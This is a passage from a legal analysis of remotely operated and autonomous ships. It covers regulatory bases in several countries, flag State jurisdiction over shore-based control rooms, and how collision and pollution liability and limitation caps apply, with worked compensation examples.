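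The better reading is that A had to make sure somebody did. A is the Company under the ISM Code, which expects the Company to check periodically that anyone performing delegated safety tasks acts in line with the Company's responsibilities. B's system only supplements A's. A's contract with B may affect which of them ultimately pays compensation, but it does not remove A's duty to the flag State. B should be scrutinized too, since a competent ROC company would ask what had changed before supervising a ship with new software.

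The master's position is also awkward if B employs the master. MCA guidance on remotely operated workboats gives the master overriding authority on safety and the right to request the Company's assistance. But the Company is A, while B's managers set the master's shifts and can dismiss them. Similarly, the designated person is guaranteed access to A's senior management but not to B's.

A flag State could address these problems when it approves the ROC by requiring one joint document that names the company responsible for each shared task, including updating software, changing staffing and preserving logs. The two companies should audit that document together and synchronise the clocks in their logs. If the clocks differ by a minute, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator had two minutes to act or three. The designated person should also have direct access to B's senior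 management, so that a master's report of an unsafe workload can reach the people able to hire another navigator.

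## Choosing a basis in national law

IMO's Code is voluntary, so a maritime authority that wants to enforce it needs powers under national law. Without them, it may have no right to license a remote operator, enter a control room or fine a company that breaks its conditions. A State can grant permits and exemptions to individual ships, apply existing law by treating a ROC as the bridge or a remote operator as crew, or pass a special statute. France has combined all three.

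### Permits and exemptions

A permit suits a State with only a few such ships. The authority exempts a ship from rules it cannot meet, such as a minimum number of people on board, and attaches conditions. Norway handled Reach Remote 1 this way. Smeele, in *Switching off regulatory requirements*, presents flag State exemptions as a tool both for experimenting with highly automated vessels and for putting them into service. In the United States, companies take their requests to the Coast Guard's local port captains. The Coast Guard's August 2026 notice, *Adoption of the International Code*, explains the new Code to the industry but creates no licence for remote operators.

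The authority can adapt a permit to the ship and change the conditions as officials gain experience. But a permit binds only its holder. It can require a shipping company to keep its logs for a year, but it cannot create a criminal offence, give inspectors a right to enter another company's premises or entitle an injured fisherman to compensation. Repeated renewals can also turn a trial into a permanent service before the legislature has considered the subject.

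The Code at least makes exemptions easier to see. According to IMO, if a ship meets a SOLAS requirement by following the Code, its SOLAS certificates should show the exemption or equivalent arrangement. The record attached to the ship's MASS certificate should include a "regulatory gap analysis" and a list of the ROCs approved for the ship. A port inspector can then check which ordinary rules the flag State has set aside and which ROCs may operate the ship.

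### Treating the operator as crew

Existing law sometimes covers a person ashore without amendment. The British Merchant Shipping Act 1995, which the Maritime and Coastguard Agency cites in its guidance on remotely operated workboats, defines a master as every person except a pilot "having command or charge of a ship". The definition does not mention being on board, so it can include someone in an office.

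The French Council of State's *Draft decree laying down the procedures for implementing Order No 2021-1330* (2024) extends the rules on seafarers' qualifications to remote operators of autonomous vessels. These are people who remotely carry out any activity "directly linked to the operation of the vessel", including navigation, cargo handling, maintenance and repair. The Council's public works section approved this text in January 2024, and the draft became Decree 2024-461 in May.

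The main risk of this route is that it applies rules too broadly. Under that wording, an engineer who repairs a ship's navigation software from a laptop is arguably doing maintenance remotely, and might therefore need a seafarer's certificate. If a legislature calls someone crew, every other rule that uses the word also applies to them, including rules about lifeboats and cabins that make no sense ashore. Listing the rules that apply to remote operators would be safer than relying on the label.

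### Special statutes

South Korea's act on autonomous ships has been in force since 2025. France first legislated on the subject in an ordinance of 13 October 2021. According to the French government (2023), the ordinance created a category of "maritime drones" that are legally distinct from ships, and a separate experimental regime for autonomous ships.

Unlike a permit, a statute can create offences and powers of entry, but it can also fix definitions too early. A country that legislates in 2026 may have to amend its statute when IMO adopts the mandatory code, which it plans to do by 2030. France reduced this risk by leaving the details to decrees and ministerial orders, but the process has been slow. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *Order of XXX issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461* is a draft of the detailed operating rules for drones. France notified it to the European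 Commission on 23 December 2025, more than four years after the ordinance (notice for *Order issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461 of 22 May 2024*, 2025).

### Britain and France compared

The British rules for small craft are in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Workboat Code Edition 3* (2023), which took effect on 13 December 2023. Annex 2 covers remotely operated unmanned vessels. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains, it applies to workboats under 24 metres in load line length that are British-flagged or operating in British waters.

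The French definition of a drone depends on energy as well as size. A drone's kinetic energy, half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed, must be below 300 kilojoules. At 20 knots, the highest speed allowed, the craft must weigh less than about 5.7 tonnes. At 10 knots it could weigh up to 22.7 tonnes. The draft order allows owners to limit a drone's speed mechanically or electronically, so the owner of a 20-tonne craft could bring it into the category by capping its speed at 10 knots. Energy is a sensible basis for deciding which craft need lighter rules, because it is a rough measure of the harm a collision could do.

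| | British unmanned workboat | French maritime drone | French autonomous vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft covered | Under 24 metres, nobody on board | Over 1 metre and under 16, below 100 gross tonnage, with no people or cargo on board | Any vessel operated remotely or by its own systems, with or without seafarers on board |
| Person in charge | One master at a time | A captain, who commands any operators | The decree defines no special post |
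| Licence | A seafaring certificate and training in remote operations | A drone operator's certificate and the manufacturer's training | Seafaring qualifications and certificates |
| Workplace | A fixed or mobile ROC ashore, or a crewed vessel | A ROC away from the drone, which may be mobile | A ROC away from the vessel, which may be mobile |
| Craft per person | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum |
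| Liability | No special rule in MCA's guidance | Certain rules on shipowners' liability extend to drone owners and insurers | No special rule in the decree |

The French columns use the version of the decree that the Council of State's section approved. At 24 metres, Reach Remote 1 is too long to count as a drone under French law and would fall under the rules for autonomous vessels.

Britain requires a seafaring background even for small craft, while France has created a separate occupation for people who operate drones. Under the French decree, anyone who operates a drone without the certificate or the manufacturer's training faces a fine, and the drone's owner or operator must ensure that its staff are qualified. The certificate requirement was due to apply 18 months after the decree's publication, in about November 2025. A ministerial order of July 2024 set transitional training conditions.

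However, France also requires seafaring qualifications for larger vessels. The two countries therefore differ only on craft too small and slow to do much damage. A State could reasonably copy the French threshold, provided it recorded accidents above and below it.

The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Role Descriptor*, part of its pilot scheme for certifying remote operators, covers people who keep a navigational watch but does not yet include an engineering role. A British company that wanted to move its chief engineer ashore, as at Horten, would have to agree the engineer's qualifications with the regulator because the scheme has no matching certificate.

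### Who commands, and how many vessels

Under the MCA's guidance, the master must be physically present at "a ROC" and readily available to take control, but need not be at the ROC that is steering the vessel. If an operator in Plymouth is steering and the master is in Aberdeen, the master can take over only if the Aberdeen centre can also control the vessel. The guidance requires a formal handover of command at the end of the master's shift and forbids owners and charterers from restricting the master's decisions on safety and the marine environment.

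A French drone captain must personally meet the conditions for being a drone operator. Under the draft order, the captain must also be able to assist the operator at any time. That would prevent a company from naming a senior manager as captain if the manager could not take over the controls.

Neither country sets a maximum number of vessels per person. The MCA expects owners to assign enough operators to each vessel for the whole voyage and to plan for emergencies. If staffing falls below the minimum in exceptional circumstances, the vessel should enter a safe state until enough people are available. For example, if one of three operators fell ill overnight and the other two could not safely cover all the vessels, the owner would have to keep at least one vessel in a safe state until a replacement arrived. This gives the owner a financial reason to keep someone on call.

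The French draft would base a drone's operating conditions partly on the number of operators it needs, and the registration certificate would show those conditions. The draft also has rules for a "coordinated fleet", in which a main drone directs one or more others on a single mission. The group must stay within a radius of half a nautical mile, and a single ROC must direct it. The decree requires such operations to be declared in advance to the State's representative at sea. These limits suit survey drones moving together but would be of little use for cargo ships in different seas, each of which might need attention at a different moment.

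### Boarding, working hours and records

Both countries define their small craft as having nobody on board, so even a brief visit creates a legal problem. In its *MCA position on consultation feedback*, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency directs owners who want to run a remotely operated vessel with people on board to a separate approval process. That is reasonable for a vessel that regularly carries a crew but, as with the MASS Code's presence rule, a literal reading would also apply to a technician who comes aboard to replace a camera. A drafter could avoid this by allowing short maintenance visits while the vessel is moored or stopped.

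Remote operators who work ashore can also come under ordinary employment law. For remotely operated workboats, the MCA tells owners to consider the Working Time Regulations 1998, which generally limit the average working week to 48 hours unless the worker agrees to more. This limit is far stricter than STCW's rest rules. The MCA also recommends breaks with fresh air and natural light, and overlapping watches so that the outgoing operator has time to brief the next one.

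The French draft's rules on records are weaker than those in IMO's Code, where the retention period is 30 days. The ROC would have to record the drone's position, speed, alarms and communications, along with sound in the control room. But it would have to keep the recordings for only 48 hours, after which the system could apparently overwrite them. If a sailor reported on Monday that a drone had nearly hit a dinghy on Friday evening, the evidence might already be gone.

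### Remote navigation on rivers and canals

In Europe, crews ashore already run commercial inland vessels under permits. Inland authorities have an advantage over maritime ones because a barge is always in some State's territory and an official can usually reach it within hours. They can also vary the conditions along the route. For example, they might allow remote control on a straight canal but require a qualified person in the wheelhouse at a busy junction. The Dutch assessment of handovers in Rotterdam suggests such a requirement for vessels without a reliable fallback.

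Choosing a legal basis is harder when a vessel crosses borders. Suppose an operator in Belgium steers a container barge from Antwerp through the Netherlands to Duisburg in Germany. Each of the three countries can regulate the barge on its own waters, so the company needs a legal basis for remote control in all of them. If the permits set different conditions, the company must either follow the strictest ones all the way or change its staffing at each border. The Rhine States adopt common rules through the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which makes it a natural place to align these conditions.

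The German authorities can stop the barge if they doubt the operator's competence, but they cannot enter the control room in Belgium without Belgian consent. They can still use their control over the barge to get the operator's records, by requiring them as a condition of entry into Germany and refusing the next voyage if the company withholds them. A flag State whose ship is in mid-ocean has fewer practical options.

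### Entering another State's waters

A company that meets its flag State's requirements may also have to meet the coastal State's. The MCA tells owners of British remotely operated workboats to coordinate with the local maritime authority on qualifications before working in foreign waters. Norway is partly concerned with security. According to India Seatrade News, new Norwegian rules extend arrival notifications to unmanned and autonomous vessels and lower the reporting threshold for foreign vessels from 24 metres to 15.

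A State can justify requiring a notification more easily than requiring a licence. Under article 21 of UNCLOS, a coastal State's laws on innocent passage may not govern the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships unless they give effect to generally accepted international rules. A State has much more freedom to set conditions for entering its ports. It could therefore require a foreign remote operator to hold a particular certificate before the ship enters port, but would have a weaker case for requiring one when the ship is only passing through its territorial sea.

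### A ship under one flag, a control room in another country

Suppose a company in Portugal supervises a Liberian-flagged cargo ship with nobody on board, and the ship's logs are on a server in Ireland. One night the ship passes 50 metres from a yacht, and the yacht's skipper complains to Liberia. The Liberian authorities want to inspect the control room, question the master, who works there, and read the logs.

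*Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (Halog and Margat, 2025) explains the difficulty by separating the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. Several States may make rules for the same activity. But under the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, a State may not exercise its power in another State's territory unless international law permits it. Liberia can therefore make rules for the Portuguese control room, but it cannot send officers there to enforce them without such permission.

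| What Liberia wants | What it can do alone | Where it needs help |
|---|---|---|
| To inspect the ROC | Make access a condition of approval, and withdraw approval if the company refuses | Portugal must consent before inspectors can enter by force |
| To obtain the logs | Order the ship's Company to hand over copies | Ireland or Portugal must act if somebody has to seize them |
| To discipline the master | Suspend any certificate or recognition it has issued | The issuing State must act on a certificate from another country |
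| To stop the ship from trading | Withdraw the ship's certificates | A port State may have to detain the ship if it keeps sailing |

Liberia's strongest power is to stop the ship from trading. This can be effective before an accident, because a company that depends on the ship's income will usually let an inspector in. It is less effective afterwards, because the ROC company may already have lost the contract, may fear that the logs will expose it to a larger claim, or may have deleted files that withdrawing the ship's certificate cannot recover.

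Conventional ships are also subject to inspections by port States. As Halog and Margat point out, a remote operations centre (ROC) doesn't move, so it cannot return home for a survey or call at a port where another country's inspectors might visit it. The State where the ROC is located has to carry out any inspection that the flag State cannot.

That State may have the power to enter but no maritime rule to apply. As Stephenson Harwood describes Annex 2, it would not cover a British ROC that supervised only an Australian-flagged workboat off Perth, because the vessel is neither British nor in British waters. Health and safety inspectors could still examine the workstations, but their job is to protect the centre's staff rather than vessels off Australia. The French decree gives inspectors access to ROCs for drone inspections and vessel surveys under the decree. A State that wants to attract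 ROCs should extend such powers to centres that serve only foreign ships.

### Does the flag State's duty reach the ROC?

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag State to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships, and to assume jurisdiction over each ship's master, officers and crew. Lawyers disagree about whether these duties cover a control room on land in another country. *Autonomous Ships and the Flag State* (Ringbom, 2025) treats remote operation as one of three issues that people have seen as limiting a State's ability to approve autonomous ships.

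The case for including the ROC is mainly that a ship and the control room it depends on could form one system, and that the people in that room do what a crew used to do. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated a ship, everything on it and every person "involved or interested in its operations" as a unit linked to the flag State. A broad reading of those words includes a remote operator.

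Halog and Margat reject each version of this argument. They argue that a ROC is not a ship because it cannot move through water. The *Saiga* case concerned people and cargo with a physical connection to the ship. Article 86 limits the part of UNCLOS that contains article 94 to areas of the sea, so "crew" in article 94 should not include people on land. They acknowledge that most writers on the subject disagree.

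Their point about enforcement is stronger than their reading of article 86. Article 94 itself requires flag States to act on land, for example by keeping a register of ships. Under the ISM Code, flag States already regulate shipping companies' offices ashore, often in other countries. It would be odd for a flag State to have a duty to ensure that its ship has a qualified master but no authority to set rules for the room where that master works.

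Even if the broader reading is right, Liberia still cannot force entry to an office in Portugal. Governments seem divided on how serious the problem is. Halog and Margat cite a survey of 12 States by the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers. Some States saw no legal or practical obstacle to a ROC outside the flag State. Others mentioned unclear definitions, conflicting laws and enforcement difficulties.

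### Is a contract enough to obtain the records?

In *Access to the Logbook* (EJIL: Talk!, September 2026), Cedric Pfeiler argues that a flag State would not satisfy article 94 by relying on a contract that requires the ROC company to provide data whenever the authorities ask. The duty of control is one of due diligence, so a flag State must "do its utmost" but need not guarantee the result. Drawing on decisions of international courts, Pfeiler divides the duty into making rules, monitoring compliance and enforcing them. A State cannot monitor or enforce without the data, so in Pfeiler's view it needs agreements with other States under public international law.

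A contract's weakness is clearest in a dispute. If the Portuguese company refused to hand over the logs, Liberia might have to sue in a Portuguese or Irish court, and the system could delete the data while the case was pending. The company might also go bankrupt or argue that local privacy law prohibited the transfer. A promise of compensation would be little help to an investigator who needed to know whether an alarm had sounded.

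A treaty is not always necessary. A due diligence duty depends on what a State can reasonably do, and a flag State can refuse to approve a ROC in a country that will not cooperate. It can also require the company to copy the text log continuously to a server in the flag State. Text logs are small enough to store cheaply, and the flag State could then read them without asking anyone's permission.

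A copy would not prove that the log was complete, however. An inspector might still have to visit the ROC to check whether a logged alarm had been audible in the room, or whether the operator on duty was the person named on the roster. The flag State needs the host State's cooperation for such a visit, and existing law offers little support. Article 94(7) of UNCLOS provides for cooperation between the flag State and another State that is investigating an accident involving the flag State's ship. It places no specific duty on a State that only hosts the ROC.

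The two States should therefore agree on the arrangements before the ROC begins work. Their agreement could let flag State inspectors accompany local officials, and require the host State to secure records within 24 hours of a request and each authority to tell the other when it suspends a certificate. It should also specify whose instructions prevail in an emergency. If the Portuguese fire service ordered everyone out of the building while Liberian rules required a remote operator to remain available, the staff should leave, and the ship should enter a fallback state or be handed over to another ROC.

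### The link between ship and flag

The flag system has always depended only partly on geography. Liberia's registry has an office in Virginia, and a ship can fly the Liberian flag without ever visiting Liberia. Remote supervision weakens the link to geography further, because the people who run the ship may spend their whole careers in a country with no legal connection to the ship.

This concern reached IMO's Legal Committee in April 2026. According to LISCR (2026), the company that runs the Liberian registry, one view at the meeting was that autonomous ships must not weaken the fundamental legal link between a ship and its flag State, and that future rules should remain based on UNCLOS and preserve effective flag State control. The Committee adopted a revised road map for its work on autonomous ships but did not support setting up a working group at its next session, which it considered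 premature while the Maritime Safety Committee was still finishing the voluntary Code.

The delay leaves flag States and host States to negotiate their own arrangements. A company with ships under five flags and ROCs in three countries could need up to 15 bilateral agreements, which might conflict. A model agreement from IMO would help before a binding rule existed, and the experience-building phase would be a good time to test one.

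All of this assumes the flag is genuine. LISCR also reports that the Committee heard of more than 500 falsely flagged ships and of counterfeit certificates. A ROC company that took on such a ship would have no real flag State to approve the control room, recognise the master or receive the logs. The company should therefore confirm the ship's registration directly with the flag State's authority before its operators take control.

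## Deciding who pays for damage

A properly registered ship with an approved control room and a qualified master can still run down a fishing boat. Hill Dickinson point out that the MASS Code does not allocate liability, so the fishermen have to rely on older treaties and national law for compensation.

After a collision, the owner of the ship at fault generally pays. After an oil spill, the owner usually pays whether or not anyone was at fault. Limitation rules may cap the total in both cases. Courts will have to decide whether the owner is liable for the actions of a remote operator, a ROC company or a software maker. The answer affects whom victims can sue and how much they can recover.

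### Fault between two ships

The main treaty on collisions is the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910, text from Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide). Under it, if one vessel's fault caused the collision, that vessel pays for the damage. If both were at fault, each pays in proportion to its fault, or half if nobody can establish the proportions. If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, everyone bears their own losses.

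In a case summarised in UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the 1910 Collision Convention*, a US appeal court held that judges setting each ship's share of the damages must consider both how badly each ship behaved and how far each fault contributed to the collision. A remote operator who ignored an alert for ten minutes may therefore bear little of the blame if the other ship turned across the bow at the last moment.

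When two ships are at fault, injured people have a stronger claim than people who lose property. An injured sailor can claim the full amount from either ship, which can then seek a contribution from the other, but a cargo owner can recover from each ship only that ship's share.

The treaty also covers some accidents without contact, such as when a yacht runs aground because a MASS made a wrong turn. It does not cover damage to a bridge that a MASS hits, and national law determines who pays. Victims normally have two years to sue. A company that keeps logs for only the Code's minimum of 30 days could therefore delete the main evidence 23 months before the deadline.

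### Whose mistakes the owner pays for

The 1910 Convention refers to the fault "of the vessel" rather than of a master or crew. Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025) records discussions among seven specialists, including Ringbom, Frank Stevens and Luci Carey. They generally thought that a MASS is a "vessel" under the treaty, whether a remote operator or software controls it.

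In most countries, a shipowner is also vicariously liable for the faults of employees and others who work on the owner's behalf. The Comité Maritime International (2024) told IMO's Legal Committee that this liability is essential for victims, because the people who make the mistakes can rarely pay substantial compensation. It used "shipowner" broadly, to mean the company liable for the ship's operation.

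A remote operator who steers the ship should fall within this rule. The association expects courts to treat such an operator much like a master or officer on watch, since where someone works does not normally matter. It adds that letting an owner escape liability by contracting out the steering would be a major change in maritime law.

A separate ROC company is a slightly harder case because it is an independent business with its own managers. But under article 5 of the 1910 Convention, a ship is liable for a collision caused by its pilot's fault, even if the law required the owner to take that pilot. An owner has even less reason to object to answering for a ROC company, since it chose the company itself.

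Software makers are usually further removed from operating the ship. They may have finished their work years before the accident, and the owner may have had no control over how they did it. The association therefore expects that in most cases the owner won't be vicariously liable for a software maker's errors. The owner might be liable for the errors of a supplier that monitors the ship every day and adjusts its navigation software during the voyage, because this work is much closer to operating the ship.

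### Pollution and channelling

Oil spills from tankers come under a separate system, which IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2025) describes as a partnership between shipowners, oil receivers and States. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the tanker's owner is strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove negligence. There are a few exceptions, such as when a government's failure to maintain navigational aids was the sole cause of the spill. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly. If the owner's share does not cover the damage, a fund financed by companies that receive oil may pay additional compensation.

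The convention also channels claims to the owner. Article III(4), set out in IOPC Funds' *Texts of the Conventions* (2018), bars victims from suing certain other people under the convention "or otherwise". These include the owner's servants and agents, the crew, pilots, managers, operators and others who perform services for the ship. They lose this protection only if they caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

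A remote operator employed by the owner is a servant of the owner and therefore has this protection, whether or not "crew" includes someone ashore. An operator employed by a ROC company should also be protected, because they perform services for the ship. The ROC company could argue that it performs services for the ship too, or that it is a manager or operator. A software maker has a weaker claim, because selling a product to a shipyard is not obviously a service for a particular ship.

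Most cargo ships are not tankers, and spills of their fuel come under the 2001 Bunkers Convention. It also imposes strict liability but has no comparable protection for servants and agents. Its definition of "shipowner" includes the ship's manager and operator. A ROC company that counts as an operator would therefore be safe from claims after a tanker spill but strictly liable, alongside the owner, after a fuel spill from a container ship. A national law implementing the Bunkers Convention could specify whether supervising a ship from a ROC makes a company the ship's operator.

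| | Collision | Oil cargo from a tanker | Fuel from another cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | The owner answers for the operator's fault, but victims may also sue the operator | Protected unless the operator acted intentionally or recklessly | No protection under the treaty |
| ROC company | The owner probably answers for its fault, but victims may also sue the company | Probably protected | Strictly liable if it counts as manager or operator |
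| Software maker | Usually outside the owner's vicarious liability | Probably exposed | Exposed under national law |

The HNS Convention, which sets up a similar system for chemicals and other hazardous cargoes, is close to taking effect. LISCR reports that four more States ratified it in April 2026, bringing the total to the required 12. According to Bureau Veritas' *IMO Legal Committee 113th (LEG 113) Summary Report* (2026), the treaty also needs 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo and could enter into force on 30 November 2027 at the earliest.

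None of these treaties requires people to be on board a ship for its owner to be liable. The Comité Maritime International assumes they will apply to a MASS as to any other ship. Fault causes the greatest difficulty in collisions, for which no treaty imposes strict liability.

### A collision with 20 million SDR of damage

A 10,000-ton cargo MASS collides with a conventional ship and causes 20 million SDR of damage to it. The SDR, or special drawing right, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. A court finds the MASS 70% to blame because its remote operator responded late to an alert, and the other ship 30% to blame because it kept a poor lookout. The owner of the MASS therefore owes 14 million SDR.

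The owner can probably cap that sum under the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, as amended by its 1996 protocol. Schedule 7 of Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* lists the current limits. For property claims, the cap is 1.51 million SDR for the first 2,000 tons, plus 604 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000.

| Step | Calculation | SDR |
|---|---|---|
| Liability of the MASS | 70% of 20,000,000 | 14,000,000 |
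| Cap for the first 2,000 tons | Fixed sum | 1,510,000 |
| Cap for the next 8,000 tons | 8,000 × 604 | 4,832,000 |
| Total cap | 1,510,000 + 4,832,000 | 6,342,000 |
| Liability left unpaid | 14,000,000 − 6,342,000 | 7,658,000 |

The victim recovers about 45% of the damages for which the autonomous ship is liable, even though the limits on liability have risen. IMO's *LLMC limits* (2015) gives the previous fixed sum for property claims as 1 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR).

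The MASS would probably suffer damage too. If its repairs cost 5 million SDR, the other ship's owner would owe 30% of that, or 1.5 million. Article 5 requires the two sides to set off their claims before applying the cap. The net claim of 12.5 million still exceeds the cap, so the other ship's owner receives the full 6.342 million. If the cap were applied first, that owner would receive only 4.842 million.

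Other claimants would reduce the victim's share. If cargo on the other ship suffered 10 million SDR of damage, its owners could claim 70% of that from the MASS. Total claims, excluding the cost of repairing the MASS, would then be 21 million SDR. The cap would stay the same, so the victim's owner would receive about 4.23 million SDR and the cargo owners about 2.11 million.

Claims for death and injury have a separate, higher limit, which for this ship is 12.684 million SDR. If that is not enough, the unpaid part and the property claims share the 6.342 million SDR.

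Because the cap depends on the ship's tonnage, the owner of a small vessel may pay little for great damage. Under the British rules, the property limit for a ship below 300 tons is 500,000 SDR. An uncrewed survey vessel that small could hit a gas platform and stop production for weeks, but its owner would normally owe no more than 500,000 SDR for the platform and the lost production together. Governments accepted low limits for small ships long before they could work around the clock beside expensive offshore equipment.

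### Who could pay the remaining 7.66 million

The victim's lawyers would probably consider suing the ROC company next, but this may not produce more money. The limitation convention lets a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator use the cap, along with anyone for whose "act, neglect or default" the owner is responsible. A ROC company would normally fit one of these descriptions. The cap applies to all claims against these people together, so the victim cannot collect 6.342 million from the owner and the same again from the ROC company.

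The argument that makes the owner liable for a ROC company's mistakes therefore also entitles the company to the cap. If a court instead found that the company was too independent for the owner to be liable for it, and was neither a manager nor an operator, the company's liability would be unlimited, but the victim would have to prove that the company itself was negligent. A small ROC company might be unable to pay an uncapped claim, so it has a strong reason to insist on being called an operator.

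A software maker is more likely to face an unlimited claim, since it does not normally fit any of the descriptions. The victim might recover the missing 7.658 million SDR from the maker, but would need a legal basis for the claim and proof that a defect in the software helped to cause the collision. In the example, the remote operator's late response was the main cause, so the claim would probably fail unless the software had contributed to the delay.

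If the maker did pay, it could not necessarily pass the cost on to the shipowner. The limitation rules also apply to claims "by way of recourse or for indemnity", so the maker would have to share the same 6.342 million with the other claimants. A cautious maker will therefore try to limit its exposure in advance through its price, its insurance and its contract with the owner, though the contract cannot bind a victim who never signed it.

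### Losing the cap

Under article 4 of the limitation convention, people lose the cap on their liability if the loss resulted from their "personal act or omission" and they either intended to cause such loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such loss would probably result. Negligence is not enough, even if it is serious.

The word "personal" matters for remote supervision because an operator's recklessness, such as leaving the desk for an hour to play a video game, does not remove the owner's cap. For a company, courts generally look at the conduct of its senior management. The victim would need evidence that directors knew, for example, that one navigator could not handle four ships and that a collision of this kind would probably result.

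Remote operation may make such knowledge easier to prove, because the company's own systems produce the evidence. If every drill showed that operators needed three minutes to respond and the software gave them two, the results would be in the directors' files. But "probably" is a high standard, and a company could point to a thousand voyages without an accident. The drill results are more useful for proving negligence, which the victim has to do anyway.

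Each defendant's right to the cap depends on its own conduct. If the ROC company's directors acted recklessly without the owner's knowledge, only the ROC company would lose its cap, and the victim could claim the rest of the loss from it.

### When the software fails and the supervisor acts reasonably

The hardest case for the law is a collision in which nobody was careless. The software mistakes a ship for a rain cloud, raises no alert and shows the remote operator an empty sea. The operator watches the screen attentively and has no reason to intervene. The owner tested the software and installed every update, its maker followed the accepted standards, and the other ship was not at fault.

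Fault usually implies that somebody could and should have acted differently. The Comité Maritime International sees a "very real prospect" that everyone involved with a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) will be able to show that they took reasonable care, or that the victim will be unable to prove otherwise. English law already has a doctrine of "inevitable accident", under which a defendant is not liable for a loss that reasonable care could not have prevented, so the victim bears it.

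Courts should first check whether the supervisor acted reasonably. That depends on what the company expected of the supervisor, what the screens showed and how much time there was to respond. A person told to monitor the ship continuously has more responsibility than someone told to wait for an alarm. What counts as reasonable may change several times during a voyage, because the supervisor may watch the ship closely near the coast but not at night in open water.

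A failed data link raises the same difficulty. Some specialists in the 2025 discussions asked why a shipowner should be at fault when a satellite service breaks down, and one view was that such cases may account for a large part of MASS collisions. But a lost link is among the most foreseeable failures of a remotely supervised ship, and the MASS Code has a chapter on connectivity. An owner who sends a ship to sea without a tested response to a lost link is negligent in the ordinary sense. Fault is harder to decide when the owner prepared properly and the fallback also failed.

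If a software failure causes damage and no person was careless, the owner's liability depends largely on how "fault of the vessel" is interpreted. The owner pays if "fault" can include a defect in the ship, but not if it must mean human fault.

| What the court finds | The MASS owes, before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The MASS was 70% at fault and the other ship 30% | 14 million SDR | 6.342 million |
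| Both were at fault, but nobody can establish the proportions | 10 million | 6.342 million |
| Only the software failed, and a defect counts as fault | 20 million | 6.342 million |
| Only the software failed, and fault must be human | Nothing | Nothing |
| The cause remains unknown | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the human-fault reading, even a small mistake by the other ship, such as sailing with one light out, would make it the only vessel "at fault" if the mistake helped cause the collision. That ship might then have to pay for the damage to the MASS as well as its own. A court would surely look for a way to avoid this odd result, and the simplest is to count the software failure as a fault of the MASS.

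### Treating a defect as the ship's fault

The specialists consulted by the Comité Maritime International favoured a flexible reading of the 1910 Convention, under which nobody has to identify a negligent individual. They thought that if objects can be at fault, the treaty is already "MASS-proof", meaning that it can be applied to maritime autonomous surface ships. Legal systems based on the Napoleonic Code accept that a person can be liable for a defective object without having known of the defect. Some countries already treat a ship's hidden defects as faults of the vessel.

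This approach needs a test for defective software, since a collision alone does not prove a defect. The association's 2024 paper to IMO borrows one from product liability, under which a MASS would be defective if it did not offer the safety that the maritime world is reasonably entitled to expect. The duty could continue over time, so a ship that was safe enough five years ago might be defective today if its owner had not updated it.

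In the example, a court would have to decide whether a MASS should be able to tell a ship from a rain cloud. It could use the MASS Code, the approved operational envelope and the performance of similar systems as evidence. If a competent human lookout would have seen the ship, the owner would struggle to argue that the software was good enough.

The test would not make owners liable for every error. Even a crewed ship can collide after a manoeuvre that was reasonable at the time. The specialists generally thought the standard for a MASS should not be much higher than for a conventional ship, and some feared that a very high standard would amount to strict liability.

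This is the best option for the near future, because it requires no new treaty and leaves the loss with the business that chose the technology. Its weakness is that each country's courts would decide for themselves. Where judges tie fault closely to human conduct, victims could still recover nothing, and claimants who could choose where to sue would have a strong reason to avoid those countries.

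Article 6 of the 1910 Convention abolishes "all legal presumptions of fault" in collisions it governs, so a legislature cannot help victims of those collisions by presuming that the MASS was at fault unless its owner proves otherwise. A judge may still draw conclusions from the facts. If a MASS suddenly turned in a circle and hit an anchored ship, the judge could infer that something was wrong with the MASS without identifying the faulty line of code.

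The specialists also discussed who should pay when the cause is unknown. Their report suggests that two ships free of fault should divide the loss equally, but article 4 provides for division only between vessels "in fault". If neither ship was at fault, article 2 leaves each side with its own loss. The participants had good reason to want both software whose decisions can be explained and disclosure rules for collisions involving AI, because an owner might otherwise avoid liability when the ship's logs are too poor to establish the cause.

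### Making owners strictly liable

The Comité Maritime International describes strict liability as in some respects the most clear-cut solution, but takes no position on which option governments should choose. The owner of a maritime autonomous surface ship would pay for the damage it caused, with defined exceptions. Victims would not have to find out who wrote the software or what the operator saw. The owner profits from the technology and is well placed to reduce the risk, for example by choosing a better supplier or keeping the ship out of crowded waters.

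The main objection to strict liability for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) is fairness. If a MASS and a conventional ship behave identically, it is hard to justify making only the MASS owner pay. Allowing a defence when the victim was at fault would deal with the clearest cases, such as a crewed ship suddenly turning in front of a MASS, but the burden of proof would still fall entirely on the MASS owner.

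If strict liability applied only while software was navigating, an owner would also have an incentive to hide, after a collision, that software had been in control. Tamper-proof records of who or what controlled the ship would make this harder to hide. Applying the rule to every ship capable of autonomous operation would remove the incentive, but the rule would then also cover a ship that its crew was steering by hand.

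The 1910 Convention bases liability on fault, so governments would have to change it first. The specialists preferred an optional protocol to a new convention that would require States to leave the old one. Getting enough States to join the protocol could take years. In 1997, IMO declined to develop a general liability regime for damage that ships cause to third parties.

Strict liability would not remove the cap either. The limitation convention applies "whatever the basis of liability may be", so the victim in the worked example would still receive only 6.342 million SDR. Governments that want fuller compensation would also have to raise the limits. A modest reform could combine strict liability for injuries with fault-based liability for damage between ships. Injured people usually have less money and less access to technical evidence than shipping companies. The fairness objection also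 matters less when the victim is a fisherman with no ship to compare with the MASS.

### Relying on product liability

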